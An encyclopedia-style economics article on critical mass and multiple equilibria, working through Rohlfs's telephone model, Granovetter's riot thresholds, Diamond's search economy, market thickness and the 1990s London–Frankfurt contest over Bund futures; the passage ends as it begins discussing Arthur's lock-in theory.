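# Critical mass and multiple equilibria in market creation and technology adoption

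## How a minimum number of participants creates several equilibria

In economics, critical mass is the level of participation in a market or technology above which participation grows by itself and below which it shrinks. It matters for anything worth joining only if enough other people join, such as a telephone system, a payment card or a marketplace. The same people, facing the same costs, can then settle at almost no participation or at a high level that leaves them better off. Economists disagree about whether the outcome is decided by early history, by what people expect of one another, by the payoffs, or by a seller or organiser who can move many people at once. These explanations all build on a small body of theory from the 1970s.

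### The telephone and the basic terms

A telephone is useless if it is the only one in the world. A second telephone makes the first worth having, and each additional one makes the existing ones more valuable. Shy (2010), in *A Short Survey of Network Economics*, notes that ten subscribers form 45 possible pairs and that an eleventh adds ten more. This is a network effect, the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it or a compatible product. Network effects are one case of strategic complementarity, in which a person's gain from an action rises as more people take it. Going on strike is another, since a lone striker is easier to dismiss than one of a thousand.

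In a town where nobody has a telephone, anyone who subscribed alone would pay the fee and have no one to call, so nobody subscribes. This is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Widespread subscription is also an equilibrium, because most people would find the fee well worth paying if most of the town subscribed. An equilibrium is stable if participation returns to it after a small disturbance, as when a few subscribers move away and others soon take their place.

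One state is Pareto-superior to another if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. A town suffers from a coordination failure if it is in one equilibrium when a Pareto-superior equilibrium exists. This can happen even when everyone is sensible and well informed, because each person is making the best choice available given what the others are doing.

### Rohlfs's model of demand

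Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, turned this into a model of demand in 1974, with the launch of a video calling service in mind. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) rescales his main example so that tastes run from 0 to 1, which simplifies the arithmetic.

Let *f* be the share of the population that subscribes and *p* the price per period. Each person has a taste *w*, the amount that person would pay if everyone subscribed. Tastes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of people have tastes above 0.9, a fifth above 0.8, and so on. With only a share *f* on the network, the service is worth *w* times *f*. A person therefore subscribes if

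*wf* ≥ *p*.

Rohlfs made two simplifying assumptions. The first, which he called a uniform calling pattern, is that people care how many others subscribe but not who they are. The second is that people can join or leave at no cost. This was reasonable for Bell's customers, who rented their equipment, and it means they can decide based on the current number of subscribers, whereas a buyer of durable equipment has to guess the future number.

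To find the equilibria, note that the keenest people always subscribe first. If a share *f* subscribes, the least keen subscriber has taste 1 − *f*. In equilibrium that person must be exactly indifferent, because otherwise either some subscribers would want to leave or some outsiders would want to join. So every equilibrium with some subscribers satisfies

*p* = *f*(1 − *f*).

Zero is also an equilibrium at any positive price, since a network with nobody on it is worth nothing to anyone. (This depends on the service having no other use. Rohlfs conceded that some people might want the hardware for another purpose, or for the prestige of having it.)

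At a price of 0.16, the equation has the solutions 0.2 and 0.8. Zero is also an equilibrium, so there are three. If a fifth of the population subscribes, the price is worth paying for people with a taste of at least 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, who make up exactly a fifth of the population. If four fifths subscribe, a taste of 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 is enough, and exactly four fifths of people have at least that.

The three equilibria differ in what happens when the share of subscribers starts near them. When a share *f* subscribes, the share that wants to subscribe is 1 − *p*/*f*. If everyone adjusts in rounds, starting from a quarter of the population, the share that wants the service rises to 36 percent, then 56, 71 and 78, approaching 80. If the starting share is 19 percent instead, only about 16 percent want to stay. Once the network has shrunk to that size, it is worth slightly less than the price of 0.16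 even to the keenest person, so everybody leaves.

So 0.2 is the participation threshold. It is unstable because one extra subscriber there raises the number of people who want the service by four, so any small gain or loss grows. At 0.8, one extra subscriber raises that number by only 0.25, so small disturbances die out. Amir and Lazzati (2011) write in *Network Effects, Market Structure and Industry Performance* that studies of telecommunications markets often suggest this pattern of three equilibria with an unstable one in the middle, but Rohlfs pointed out that a less regular spread of tastes can produce many stable equilibria at one price.

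The threshold moves with the price:

| Price | Participation threshold | High stable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A higher price makes the threshold harder to reach, and a network that passes it ends up smaller. A seller might therefore start with a low price and raise it later.

### Better for everyone, and out of reach for anyone

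At a price of 0.16, subscribers gain more at the high equilibrium than at the middle one. Someone with a taste of 0.9 subscribes at both. The service is worth 0.18 to this person at the middle equilibrium, a gain of 0.02 after paying the price, and 0.72 at the high one, a gain of 0.56. Someone with a taste of 0.5 stays out at the middle equilibrium and gains 0.24 at the high one. Someone with a taste of 0.1 stays out at both and gains nothing. Moving from the middle to the high equilibrium makes nobody worse off, and nearly everyone with a taste above 0.2 gains a good deal. Users' total gains are 64 times as large at the high equilibrium (0.256 per head of the population against 0.004). At the zero equilibrium, nobody gains anything.

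Four times as many subscribers also cost the seller more to serve, so Rohlfs restricted the claim to user sets that the seller can serve without a loss. Any such set is at least as good for everyone as no service at all. He warned, however, that comparing two states leaves out the cost of getting from one to the other, which might include "ruinous (albeit temporary) promotional costs". If those costs are included, a smaller network or even none may be the better choice.

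A town of 100,000 people with no subscribers can stay that way even though a high equilibrium exists, because nobody gains by joining alone. A lone subscriber pays 0.16, receives nothing, and raises *f* by only one hundred-thousandth, which is too little to persuade anyone else to join, so that person would cancel. Small groups face a similar problem. If a group with share *g* of the population agrees to join together, its least keen member has a taste of at most 1 − *g* and so gains at most *g*(1 − *g*) − 0.16. This is negative for any group smaller than a fifth of the town, so a pact that leaves no member worse off needs at least 20,000 people. Rohlfs thought that getting even six to eight people to agree on a joint purchase could be far from trivial.

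### Why the network collapses above a price of 0.25

The product *f*(1 − *f*) is largest at *f* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. No positive equilibrium exists at any higher price, even though three quarters of the population would value the service at more than 0.25 if everyone subscribed.

Suppose the whole population starts out subscribed at a price of 0.26. The 26 percent with tastes below 0.26 leave. The network is now worth only 74 percent as much to each person who remains, so some of them find the price too high and leave too, which lowers its value again. The share of people subscribed falls to 65 percent, then 60, then 57. The decline slows near one half, where the price is only slightly more than the marginal subscriber would pay, then speeds up again, and by the fourteenth round nobody is left.

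At a price of 0.26, people would on average be better off with everyone subscribed than with no service, since the average taste is 0.5. Yet the empty network here is not a coordination failure in the sense defined above, because it is the only equilibrium. With everyone subscribed, the least keen quarter would be paying more than the service is worth to them, so getting everyone to join on the same day would have no lasting effect. The terms would have to change, for example through a lower price for people with weak tastes.

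The example also shows that strategic complementarity is not enough to create several equilibria. Each person's gain rises with the number of others at a price of 0.26 as well as at 0.16. Several equilibria also require that, over some range, one more participant brings in more than one other, and that this range lies where participation can switch from shrinking to growing.

### Size that lasts and size that grows

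A network that has passed its critical mass tends to expand. Critical mass is therefore different from the smallest size at which something can keep going, though the two are easy to confuse. Ten Kate and Niels (2024), in *Critical Mass and Mature Equilibria for Two-Sided Platforms*, trace the term to nuclear physics, where it refers to the amount of uranium that sets off a chain reaction, and insist that the economic term should keep that meaning. A village may need a certain number of households to support basic services, and a factory may need a certain output to cover its costs, but neither tends to expand just because it has passed that size.

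In the example at a price of 0.16, a network starts to grow just above 0.2, but the smallest positive size at which it settles is 0.8. A network of 0.3 will therefore keep growing until it reaches 0.8. The high equilibrium in this model contains at least half the population at any price, so a small telephone network cannot be stable.

The seller's break-even point can fall above or below the threshold. Suppose running the network costs a fixed 0.08 per head of population. At a price of 0.16, the seller breaks even when half the population subscribes, so a network with 30% of the population loses money while it grows. If the fixed cost were only 0.016 per head, the seller would break even at a tenth of the population, and a network with 15% would be profitable while it shrank. Profit or loss at one date is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has passed its threshold. Rohlfs made a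 related distinction between the viability of a service, meaning that some set of users exists whom the seller can serve without a loss, and the start-up problem of reaching such a set from nothing.

### When it matters who joins

The threshold of 0.2 holds when the first users are the keenest people in the population. With other first users, the outcome can depend on the order in which people act. Suppose the price is 0.16 and the network starts with the 18 percent of the population whose tastes lie between 0.64 and 0.82. All of them want to leave, because even the keenest values the service at less than 0.15, while outsiders with tastes above 0.89 want to join. If the outsiders join first, the network reaches 29 percent, the original users want to stay, and the network grows to 80 percent. If the original users leave first, it falls to zero. If the first 18 percent had been the keenest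 people, the network would have shrunk to zero whatever the order, because no outsiders would have wanted to join. Rohlfs proved that the order also makes no difference when everyone subscribes at the start, which always leads to the largest equilibrium, or when nobody does, which always leads to the smallest.

Real callers also care a great deal about who else has a telephone. Rohlfs described a population in which each person wants the service if at least three of their five main contacts have it. There is one equilibrium in which nobody subscribes and another in which everybody does, and there may be any number of equilibria in between, depending on who knows whom. If people fall into separate groups that call only among themselves, each group has its own threshold, and one group can be fully connected while another has no telephones.

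The telephone is the standard illustration and shows clearly what a network effect is, but it probably needed a much smaller critical mass than the uniform model implies. Two people who badly want to talk to each other can agree to subscribe together, and they need nobody else. Rohlfs thought that growth from such pairs probably explains much of the telephone's early success, and noted that the telephone spread widely while it was still a private-line service. The model better fits a service that is hardly worth having for the sake of one contact, as video calling may have been in 1974.

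### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter arrived at a similar structure by studying riots. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) gives each member of a crowd a personal threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The participation threshold, by contrast, belongs to the whole group. A personal threshold reflects the costs and benefits of acting, so someone who fears arrest will wait for a larger crowd.

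In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, and their average thresholds differ by only 0.01. Yet Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

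In the original crowd, 100 rioters is the only equilibrium. After the substitution, 100 is still an equilibrium, but so is one rioter. A crowd that starts with no rioters now stops at one, because nobody has a threshold of 1. If a second person had joined for any reason, both people with a threshold of 2 would have been willing to riot, and the chain would have continued to 100.

Granovetter checked whether the result depended on the contrived case of an unbroken sequence of 100 thresholds. He took personal thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and varied only their spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters increases slowly to about six. Just past that point it jumps to nearly 100. Below the critical spread there are a low equilibrium, an unstable one and a high one. As the spread grows, the low and unstable equilibria move together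 until they meet and vanish, leaving only the high one. A gradual change in conditions also produces a sudden change in the outcome in Rohlfs's telephone example, where the unstable and high equilibria meet at a price of 0.25 and only zero remains above it.

The chance make-up of a group can have the same effect. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, slightly more than half of them will produce no rioters or just one. Two towns with identical populations could then have very different histories only because different people happened to join the crowd.

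This fragility may not fully carry over to real groups, because everyone in the example follows a fixed rule exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective result less sensitive to such details. The crowd with the gap suggests why, since one person acting on a whim is enough to get it past the gap. The example still shows that a group's average willingness to act does not determine what the group will do.

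Granovetter's model also omits how much people like the final result, which Rohlfs's model includes. A personal threshold specifies only when someone will act. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to steal cars but joined in because refusing would have cost them status. High participation was therefore bad for most of them. The high equilibrium in the telephone example is Pareto-superior because each new user is assumed to benefit the others and harm nobody. This assumption is specific to telephones and does not follow from the existence of a threshold.

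### Schelling and tipping

Granovetter took the idea of personal thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to study neighbourhoods. The phrase "tipping point" is older, and *Situationism*, in The New Republic, credits it to the sociologist Morton Grodzins, who suggested in 1957 that most white residents would leave a neighbourhood once the minority share passed a certain level, usually about 20 percent. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) explains how this can happen. Residents differ in the mix of neighbours they will accept. When the least tolerant leave, the mix shifts, which prompts the next least tolerant to leave, and so on. Even fairly tolerant residents, who would have stayed after the original change, end up leaving (Easterly, 2009, *The Tipping Point*).

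This is the same process as the collapse of the telephone network at a price of 0.26, but with different actors. Tipping is self-reinforcing movement to one equilibrium once a threshold has been crossed, and it can lead to a better or a worse state. In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther show that a population can be tipped into an equilibrium that is Pareto-superior to the others, and they characterise the smallest set of people whose switch would do so.

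*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* groups Schelling's and Granovetter's models together. Schelling mostly asked which states are equilibria, while Granovetter asked which state a group reaches if it starts with no participants. Anyone trying to launch a market needs to answer both questions. Granovetter's question also led him to notice how abruptly the outcome can change.

### How this differs from the prisoner's dilemma

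There is another well-known way for a group to end up worse off than it could be. In the prisoner's dilemma each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, and yet everyone would be better off if all cooperated. The difference is easiest to see with two people. Suppose a telephone costs 1 and is worth 3 if the other person has one too. Suppose also that two neighbours can each pay 3 towards lighting their shared path, and that each contribution is worth 2 to both of them. One person's net gain is then:

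| | Both take part | Only this person does | Only the other does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path lighting | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In both cases, it is an equilibrium for neither person to take part, though each would be better off if both did. The cases differ in what a person gets by dropping out while the other continues. A telephone subscriber who drops out goes from a gain of 2 to nothing, so two subscribers stay subscribed. A neighbour who stops paying for lighting goes from a gain of 1 to a gain of 2, because the other's lamp still shines on the path. Each is therefore tempted to stop paying, so both paying is not an equilibrium.

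Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, draws a major distinction between two kinds of group problem. In some, an improvement is self-enforcing once people have reached it or confidently expect it, so getting people to talk may be enough. In others, the improvement lasts only while it is supported by coercion, an enforceable contract or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

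It can be hard to tell whether a real case is a coordination failure or a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's title refers to ice hockey players who, in 1969, played without helmets although many thought it foolish. One player told *Newsweek* that he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind a rule that made all of them wear one. That sounds like a coordination failure. But many players also believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage on the ice. If they were right to act on that belief, each would want to take his helmet off even if all the others kept theirs on, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Both accounts are consistent with nobody wearing a helmet. The league could distinguish them by requiring helmets, then withdrawing the rule and seeing whether players kept wearing them.

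Some technologies combine a participation threshold with free riding. Schelling's example was citizens' band radio, a short-range system for private users. When hardly anyone has a set, there is nobody to talk to, but once enough people have one, others find a set worth buying. When nearly everyone has one, the last few can save the expense by borrowing a friend's, so even the high-adoption equilibrium leaves some people without a set. Free riding does not arise in Rohlfs's model, because people without a subscription get no benefit from other people's subscriptions.

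Schelling showed that when the benefit depends on the number of participants rather than their share of the population, the same payoffs can produce a prisoner's dilemma in a small population and two equilibria in a larger one. The small population has too few people to reach the number at which taking part becomes each person's own best choice.

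## Why thin markets stay thin, and when two markets can coexist

A marketplace faces the same start-up problem as a telephone network, since buyers and sellers each come for the other. Economists call the number of buyers and sellers in a market its thickness, and trades are easier to find in a thicker market. In a thin market, goods take a long time to sell, which discourages people from bringing them and keeps the market thin. Unlike telephone users, however, sellers compete with other sellers and buyers with other buyers, and this competition can allow two rival markets to coexist.

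### Diamond's island

In 1982 the economist Peter Diamond modeled an economy in which it is hard to find someone to trade with. People on an island pick coconuts from palm trees of different heights, but a taboo stops them from eating nuts they picked themselves. Each person is either looking for a tree worth climbing or carrying a nut and looking for someone to swap with. After a swap, both people eat and start looking for trees again. Climbing a tall tree takes more effort, so it is worthwhile only for someone who expects to find a partner fairly soon.

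Let *e* be the share of people carrying goods. Each person without goods comes across opportunities to produce at an average rate *a*. People accept any opportunity that costs no more than some cutoff *c\**, and *G*(*c\**) is the share of opportunities that cheap. Someone carrying a good finds a partner at a rate *b*(*e*), which rises with the number of other people carrying goods. Activity is steady when goods enter and leave the market equally fast:

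*a*(1 − *e*)*G*(*c\**) = *e b*(*e*).

The left side is the share of people without goods, times the opportunities each comes across, times the fraction they accept. The right side is the share of people with goods, times the rate at which each trades one away.

The cutoff depends in turn on the speed of trade. If *y* is the value of a good to the person who eats it, *r* the interest rate and *m* the average cost of the opportunities people accept, then

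*b*(*e*)(*y* − *c\**) = *rc\** + *aG*(*c\**)(*c\** − *m*).

The left side is the expected gain from trading a good that cost *c\** to make. The right side contains the two costs of holding the good, which are the interest on *c\** and the opportunities to make one at lower cost that the holder has to pass up.

Suppose a good is worth 100, people without goods get one opportunity a month, and interest is 1 percent a month. One opportunity in ten costs 40 and the rest cost 90. Someone carrying a good finds a partner at a rate of 2*e* a month. Two steady states are then:

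| | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people carrying goods | 20% | 50% |
| Average wait for a partner | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| Highest cost people accept | 86 | 92 |
| Goods produced per 100 people per month | 8 | 50 |

Making a good for 90 brings an expected gain of 4 a month in the low state and 10 in the high one. Holding it costs 5.9 a month, of which 0.9 is interest and 5 is the value of missed cheap opportunities. So people turn down the expensive opportunities when activity is low, which keeps it low, and accept them when it is high. After subtracting production costs, the average person gains 4.8 a month in the low state and 7.5 in the high one. If people expect the current speed of trade to last, the participation threshold lies where 20*e* = 5.9, with just under 30 percent of people carrying goods. (No trade at all is a steady state too, since nobody makes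 a good they can never swap, but it takes only a handful of people with goods to get away from it.)

The official background paper for the 2010 Nobel Prize in economics, which Diamond shared, traces the multiple steady states to a search externality. Someone who brings a good to market shortens the wait for everyone already there, but ignores that benefit when deciding whether to produce. Diamond argued that a government could therefore have reason to manage total demand to steer the economy towards the best equilibrium.

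The result depends on *b* rising with *e*. If people found partners equally fast no matter how many others were searching, the cutoff would be the same at every level of activity and there would be only one steady state. A slow market is therefore trapped only if more participants would make it faster.

### Which goods need a thick market most

Diamond's islanders all want coconuts, so any two people carrying them can trade. Barter is usually harder because each person has to own what the other wants, a condition economists call the double coincidence of wants. If there are ten equally common goods and tastes are unrelated to possessions, a stranger has what I want one time in ten and wants what I have one time in ten, so both are true one time in a hundred.

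Money helps because a seller no longer needs to want anything the buyer owns. But the choice of which good to use as money also depends on market thickness. In the model in *Thick Market Externality and Concentration of 'Money'*, a heavily traded good has a smaller gap between its buying and selling prices. This makes it cheaper to use for payment, which further increases trade in it, and the economy can end up with a single medium of exchange.

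Even with money, a buyer has to meet a seller whose costs are below what the buyer will pay. *The matching benefits of market thickness* (Loertscher and Muir, 2025) compares trade between isolated pairs with trade in a very large market, and finds that thickness helps most with niche goods, where many potential buyers have values too low, and many potential sellers have costs too high, to trade profitably with almost anyone.

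Gathering traders in one place increases trade proportionally more for goods that few people want or can supply. Suppose one in ten potential buyers wants a rare record and one in ten potential sellers has a copy to spare. If buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, 1 percent of pairs trade. If they all meet in one place, every interested buyer can find a willing seller, and trade rises tenfold. For a good that nine in ten buyers want and nine in ten sellers can supply, the same change raises trade only from 81 to 90 percent.

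This also gives whoever runs the large market considerable power. If every trade is worth the same, the operator in the record example could take almost 90 percent of the gains before traders would do better in random pairs. For the common good, the limit would be 10 percent. Loertscher and Muir find that traders of niche goods are the most exposed to an intermediary's market power. They also find that, for a sufficiently niche good, a thick market run for maximum profit produces more total gains than perfectly efficient trade between pairs. An operator that gains so much from a thick market might well pay one side to join.

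### Entering on a guess about the others

Traders on a stock exchange seldom have to search for a partner, but the number of other traders still matters because selling a large holding to a few buyers drives the price down during the sale. A market is deep if it can absorb large orders without much change in price. Marco Pagano's *Trading Volume and Asset Liquidity* (1989) models depth as the result of many separate decisions to take part.

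In Pagano's model, traders arrive with random amounts of a risky asset and trade to share the risk. *Knife-Edge or Plateau* (Ellison and Fudenberg 2003) gives formulas for a version of this model that make it easy to calculate how the number of traders affects trading. Suppose one trader arrives with 100 units and nobody else has any. In a market of four, this trader sells only 50, because selling more would move the price too far. In a market of forty, the trader sells 95, and the price moves only a tenth as much.

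Each trader has to decide whether to take part before knowing how many others will. Suppose taking part costs 6 and is worth 10 − 40/*N* to each of *N* participants, so that everyone just breaks even with ten participants. A trader who expects fewer than nine others stays away, and if everyone expects this, nobody takes part. As Pagano puts it, pessimistic guesses can leave a market trapped with little trade and poor liquidity, meaning that it is hard to sell an asset quickly without a loss.

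Many new markets fail. *Features of a successful contract*, a Bank of England article, looked at 16 futures contracts that the London futures exchange created between 1982 and 1994, and found that the exchange had withdrawn five for lack of demand. It describes this as normal for the industry. The failure rate alone is weak evidence for Pagano's trap, though, since a contract that nobody needs would fail even if everyone expected it to succeed.

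The same reasoning applies when traders choose between two places to trade. Dönges and Heinemann (2001), in *Competition for Order Flow as a Coordination Game*, study a crossing network, an electronic system that matches buy and sell orders directly. It is cheaper than a dealer, but an order goes unfilled if no matching order arrives. Suppose an immediate trade is worth 10, the dealer charges 5 and the network charges 1. A trader gains 5 for certain from the dealer, or 9 from the network if the order is matched, so the network is worth choosing only if the chance of a match is at least 56 percent. With an average of ten buyers and ten sellers, their formula implies that the network needs about 29 percent of all traders to offer that chance. Traders leave for the dealer if the network's share is below that level, and all move to the network if it is above.

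In Pagano's model, too, an equilibrium in which two equally costly exchanges share trade is unstable, and trade tends to concentrate on one of them. If their costs differ, both may survive, with large traders paying more to trade in the deeper market and small traders using the cheaper one. Pagano found that dividing trade between two exchanges lowers welfare, but could not rank the outcomes when the alternative to the exchange was searching privately for a trading partner.

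### When liquidity disappears suddenly

A market can also lose liquidity without losing traders. *Market opacity and fragility* (Cespa and Vives, 2025) models two groups of investors who arrive one after the other, each wanting to offset some risk, and dealers who stand ready to trade with them. If the second group can see that the first has been selling heavily, some of its members buy at the low price, which cushions the fall. Without that information, they may sell while the price is already falling. Trading then becomes riskier, and the market may settle into either of two self-sustaining patterns, in which the price depends mostly on the first group's needs or mostly on the second's.

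Normally, when trading becomes more expensive, people trade less, which gives the market time to recover. But Cespa and Vives find that when information about orders is poor enough, demand for immediate trades can rise with the cost of trading. The investors who pay the most then trade most intensely. If investors' needs become more uncertain or dealers become more cautious, the market can move from a single liquid equilibrium to an illiquid one. Cespa and Vives propose better information about orders, which in their calculations raises total welfare when the equilibrium is unique, although dealers may lose.

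Cespa and Vives connect the model to events such as 24 August 2015, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1,100 points in the first five minutes of trading. At one point, the prices of two very similar funds, which normally move together, were $21 apart. Traders who would usually have profited from such a gap held back because they lacked reliable prices. This fits the model but is a weak test of it, because Cespa and Vives set out to explain such days.

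### Why two markets need not merge into one

Ellison and Fudenberg show that two markets for the same good can coexist even when one is slightly larger, because a seller who switches markets adds to the competition among sellers in the new one. That makes the new market worse for sellers, including the one who moved. Without this effect, if everyone preferred the larger market, a split of 51 to 49 would be enough to start tipping all trade into it, and an even split would last only as long as it was exact.

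*Location choice in two-sided markets with indivisible agents* (Anderson, Ellison and Fudenberg, 2010) discusses an auction model that can be illustrated with ten buyers and five sellers. Each seller has one item and will accept any price. Each buyer wants one item and learns its value to them, between 0 and 1, only after choosing a market. Every item in a market sells for the highest losing bid there. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a market with *S* sellers and *B* buyers (*B* ≥ *S*) has an average price of (*B* − *S*)/(*B* + 1) and an average gain per buyer of *S*(*S* + 1)/(2*B*(*B* + 1)).

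Suppose two sellers and four buyers are in one market and three sellers and six buyers are in the other:

| | Smaller market | Larger market |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's average gain | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Same seller's gain after moving to the other market | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Buyer's average gain | 0.150 | 0.143 |
| Same buyer's gain after moving to the other market | 0.107 | 0.100 |

The price is 0.43 in the larger market, which has three sellers, and 0.40 in the smaller one. If a seller moved from the smaller market to the larger, the price there would fall to 0.29, so the seller stays. Nobody else gains by moving either, so this split is an equilibrium.

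A market with one seller and two buyers can also survive beside one with four sellers and eight buyers, though only just, since the lone seller would do equally well in either. If the smaller market has one seller and one buyer, it collapses. There is no losing bid, so the price is zero, the seller leaves, and the buyer has to follow. In this model, a market tips only once it has fallen below a critical size.

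Merging the markets with two and three sellers would raise total gains by less than 3 percent, but it would lower the buyers' average gain to 0.136. So the split in this example is not a coordination failure, even though a single market would be more efficient.

### How large the smaller market has to be

Ellison and Fudenberg argue that these effects matter in large markets too. One more seller hardly changes the price when there are already thousands, but the advantage of being in a larger market also shrinks as markets grow. A market with 20,000 traders is only slightly better than one with 10,000. In many models, the price effect and the size advantage both fall in proportion to one over the number of traders, so it is a mistake to ignore only one of them.

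They derive a minimum share for the smaller market when both markets have the same ratio of sellers to buyers and numbers are large. In the usual case it is

1/2 − 1/(2*r*),

where *r* is 1 plus twice the ratio of the scale advantage to the effect of one more competitor. They calculate *r* for each side and use the larger value. If there is no advantage to scale, *r* is 1 and even a very small market can survive. As the advantage grows, the minimum approaches one half and only markets of nearly equal size can coexist. In a large version of the auction example, *r* is 2 and the minimum share is a quarter. Anderson and colleagues allow the ratio of sellers to buyers to differ a little between the markets, and their formula lowers this to an eighth.

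Ellison and Fudenberg also apply the result to Pagano's exchanges, after dividing Pagano's traders into likely buyers and likely sellers. With one plausible set of numbers, an exchange can survive only with at least about 27 percent of the traders. The figure is very sensitive to how much traders' needs vary, so it is better to treat it as an illustration than as an estimate for real exchanges.

These calculations allow for fractions of a trader. Anderson and colleagues required whole people and found that this can matter a lot. If 100 buyers and 101 sellers split so that each market has 50 buyers, one market could have 51 sellers and the other 50. A buyer who moves from the second market to the first then gains, because the first now has 51 of each, which is the same ratio in a larger market. They prove that every other division also fails, so whenever there is exactly one more seller than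 buyers, all trade must end up in one place, however large the market. But this is a special case. In most large markets, and in particular whenever the ratio of one side to the other is not too close to a whole number, they find a wide range of splits in which nobody gains by moving.

The two-market result fails if the benefits of size grow without bound, as they might for shoppers who always value more variety. It also fails if one side does not care about the ratio of buyers to sellers. Rohlfs's model of a telephone network has no competing sides, so nothing in it offsets the attraction of the larger network.

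The distribution of American furniture factories is consistent with the theory. Ellison and Fudenberg report that, of 219 large plants making upholstered furniture in 2000, North Carolina had 74, Mississippi 52 and California 27, while nineteen states had none. This looks more like a few viable centres above a minimum size than a single dominant one. Other causes could produce the same distribution, and the count does not show what would happen if a firm moved.

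### German bond futures, from London to Frankfurt

A contest between two exchanges in the 1990s shows how coexistence can end. Bund futures are contracts to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds at a later date. Since 1988, traders had bought and sold them on the floor of the London exchange, LIFFE, by shouting and signalling their orders. A group of German banks set up a computerised exchange in Frankfurt, the DTB, which later became part of Eurex. The two began competing in November 1990, according to Euromoney's *Future exchanges sorry Liffe says DTB*.

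Frankfurt remained the smaller market for years. Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, puts its share at 24 percent in 1993, and The Independent reported 25 percent at the start of 1996. The final shift away from London was much faster. In April 1998 alone, London's monthly volume fell from 3.23 million contracts to 1.56 million, The Independent reported the following month.

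| Date | London | Frankfurt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 76% | 24% | Pirrong |
| Start of 1996 | 75% | 25% | The Independent |
| January 1997 | about 65% | about 35% | Pirrong |
| September 1997 | 57% | 43% | The Independent |
| December 1997 | 60% | 40% | Pirrong |
| March 1998 | about 30% | about 70% | The Independent |
| April 1998 | 19% | 81% | The Independent |
| July 1998 | under 5% | over 95% | Pirrong |
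| October 1998 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | Pirrong |

The figures for 1997 do not fully agree. *Battle of the bourses* (Callaway 1998) reports that London's share fell from 75 percent to 10 percent in the twelve months to June 1998, which implies a higher starting point than Pirrong's volume data. Pirrong also says that London lost 1.1 percentage points a month during 1997, which would have left it with about 53 percent in December rather than 60. Still, all the accounts show that London's losses accelerated sharply in 1998. Pirrong calculates that it lost 8 points a month between January and July.

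The acceleration in Frankfurt's market share is consistent with tipping, but market shares alone cannot separate the effect of crossing a threshold from the effect of lower fees. Frankfurt passed 50 percent in January 1998, the same month it capped each user's total trading fees. The cap meant that medium and large traders paid nothing for an extra trade. London did not respond until 27 March, when it cut its fee from 42 pence a contract to 25.

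Pirrong's measures of trading costs offer a little evidence that traders took depth with them as they moved. In mid-1997 a large order moved the price considerably less in London than in Frankfurt. By November the effect was about equal, and by March 1998 it was clearly smaller in Frankfurt. But the gap between buying and selling prices in London hardly changed until London's share had fallen below 18 percent in June. *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998) also found that the variable costs of trading on the two exchanges were similar while both were active. Pirrong concludes that fees and cheaper processing decided the contest, and that a difference of around 3 percent of total trading costs was enough.

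For much of the seven years that the London and Frankfurt markets coexisted, many traders may not have been choosing freely between them. Most of Frankfurt's early business came from German banks, while traders in London and the United States mostly used London. Frankfurt offered screens in London only from March 1996 and got permission to install them in the United States a year later. Limited access would be a simpler explanation for the coexistence than Ellison and Fudenberg's.

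The theory is also a poor fit for two very large exchanges with different fees. In a market that size, one trader's arrival barely changes the price, so even a small saving on fees is enough reason to move. Two such exchanges can coexist because of this price effect only if their costs are almost equal. Pirrong doubts that this kind of coexistence is common in finance, and attributes most surviving secondary exchanges to their practice of admitting only traders who are unlikely to have inside information.

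Lower costs were not enough for Frankfurt either. Pirrong thinks that the German banks' orders between 1990 and 1997 gave its exchange enough depth for its fees to matter, and that a cheaper exchange without such backing might have stayed empty. London's exchange was later in that position. Parsons and Watkins reported in *NYSE Liffe challenges Eurex with German govt bond futures* that, fifteen years after it lost the contract, its new owners were preparing to offer German bond futures again, against a Eurex that still dominated the market.

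## The view that early history decides

Frankfurt's exchange won the trade in German bond futures partly because German banks had supported it while it was small. Many economists think that early advantages, even slight and accidental ones, often settle such contests. Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that if several firms each became more efficient as they grew, the market would go to whichever got a good start, but he could not say which one that would be. In 1983, W. Brian Arthur proposed treating the start as a matter of chance and studying how chance determines the winner. Four leading journals rejected his paper over six years, as Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. It has since been cited more than 13,000 times, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

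### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) starts with an island where cars have just arrived and no rule exists about which side of the road to use. People choose more or less at random until one side gets well ahead, and then everyone has a good reason to use it. A dog running into the road on the first morning could affect which side wins.

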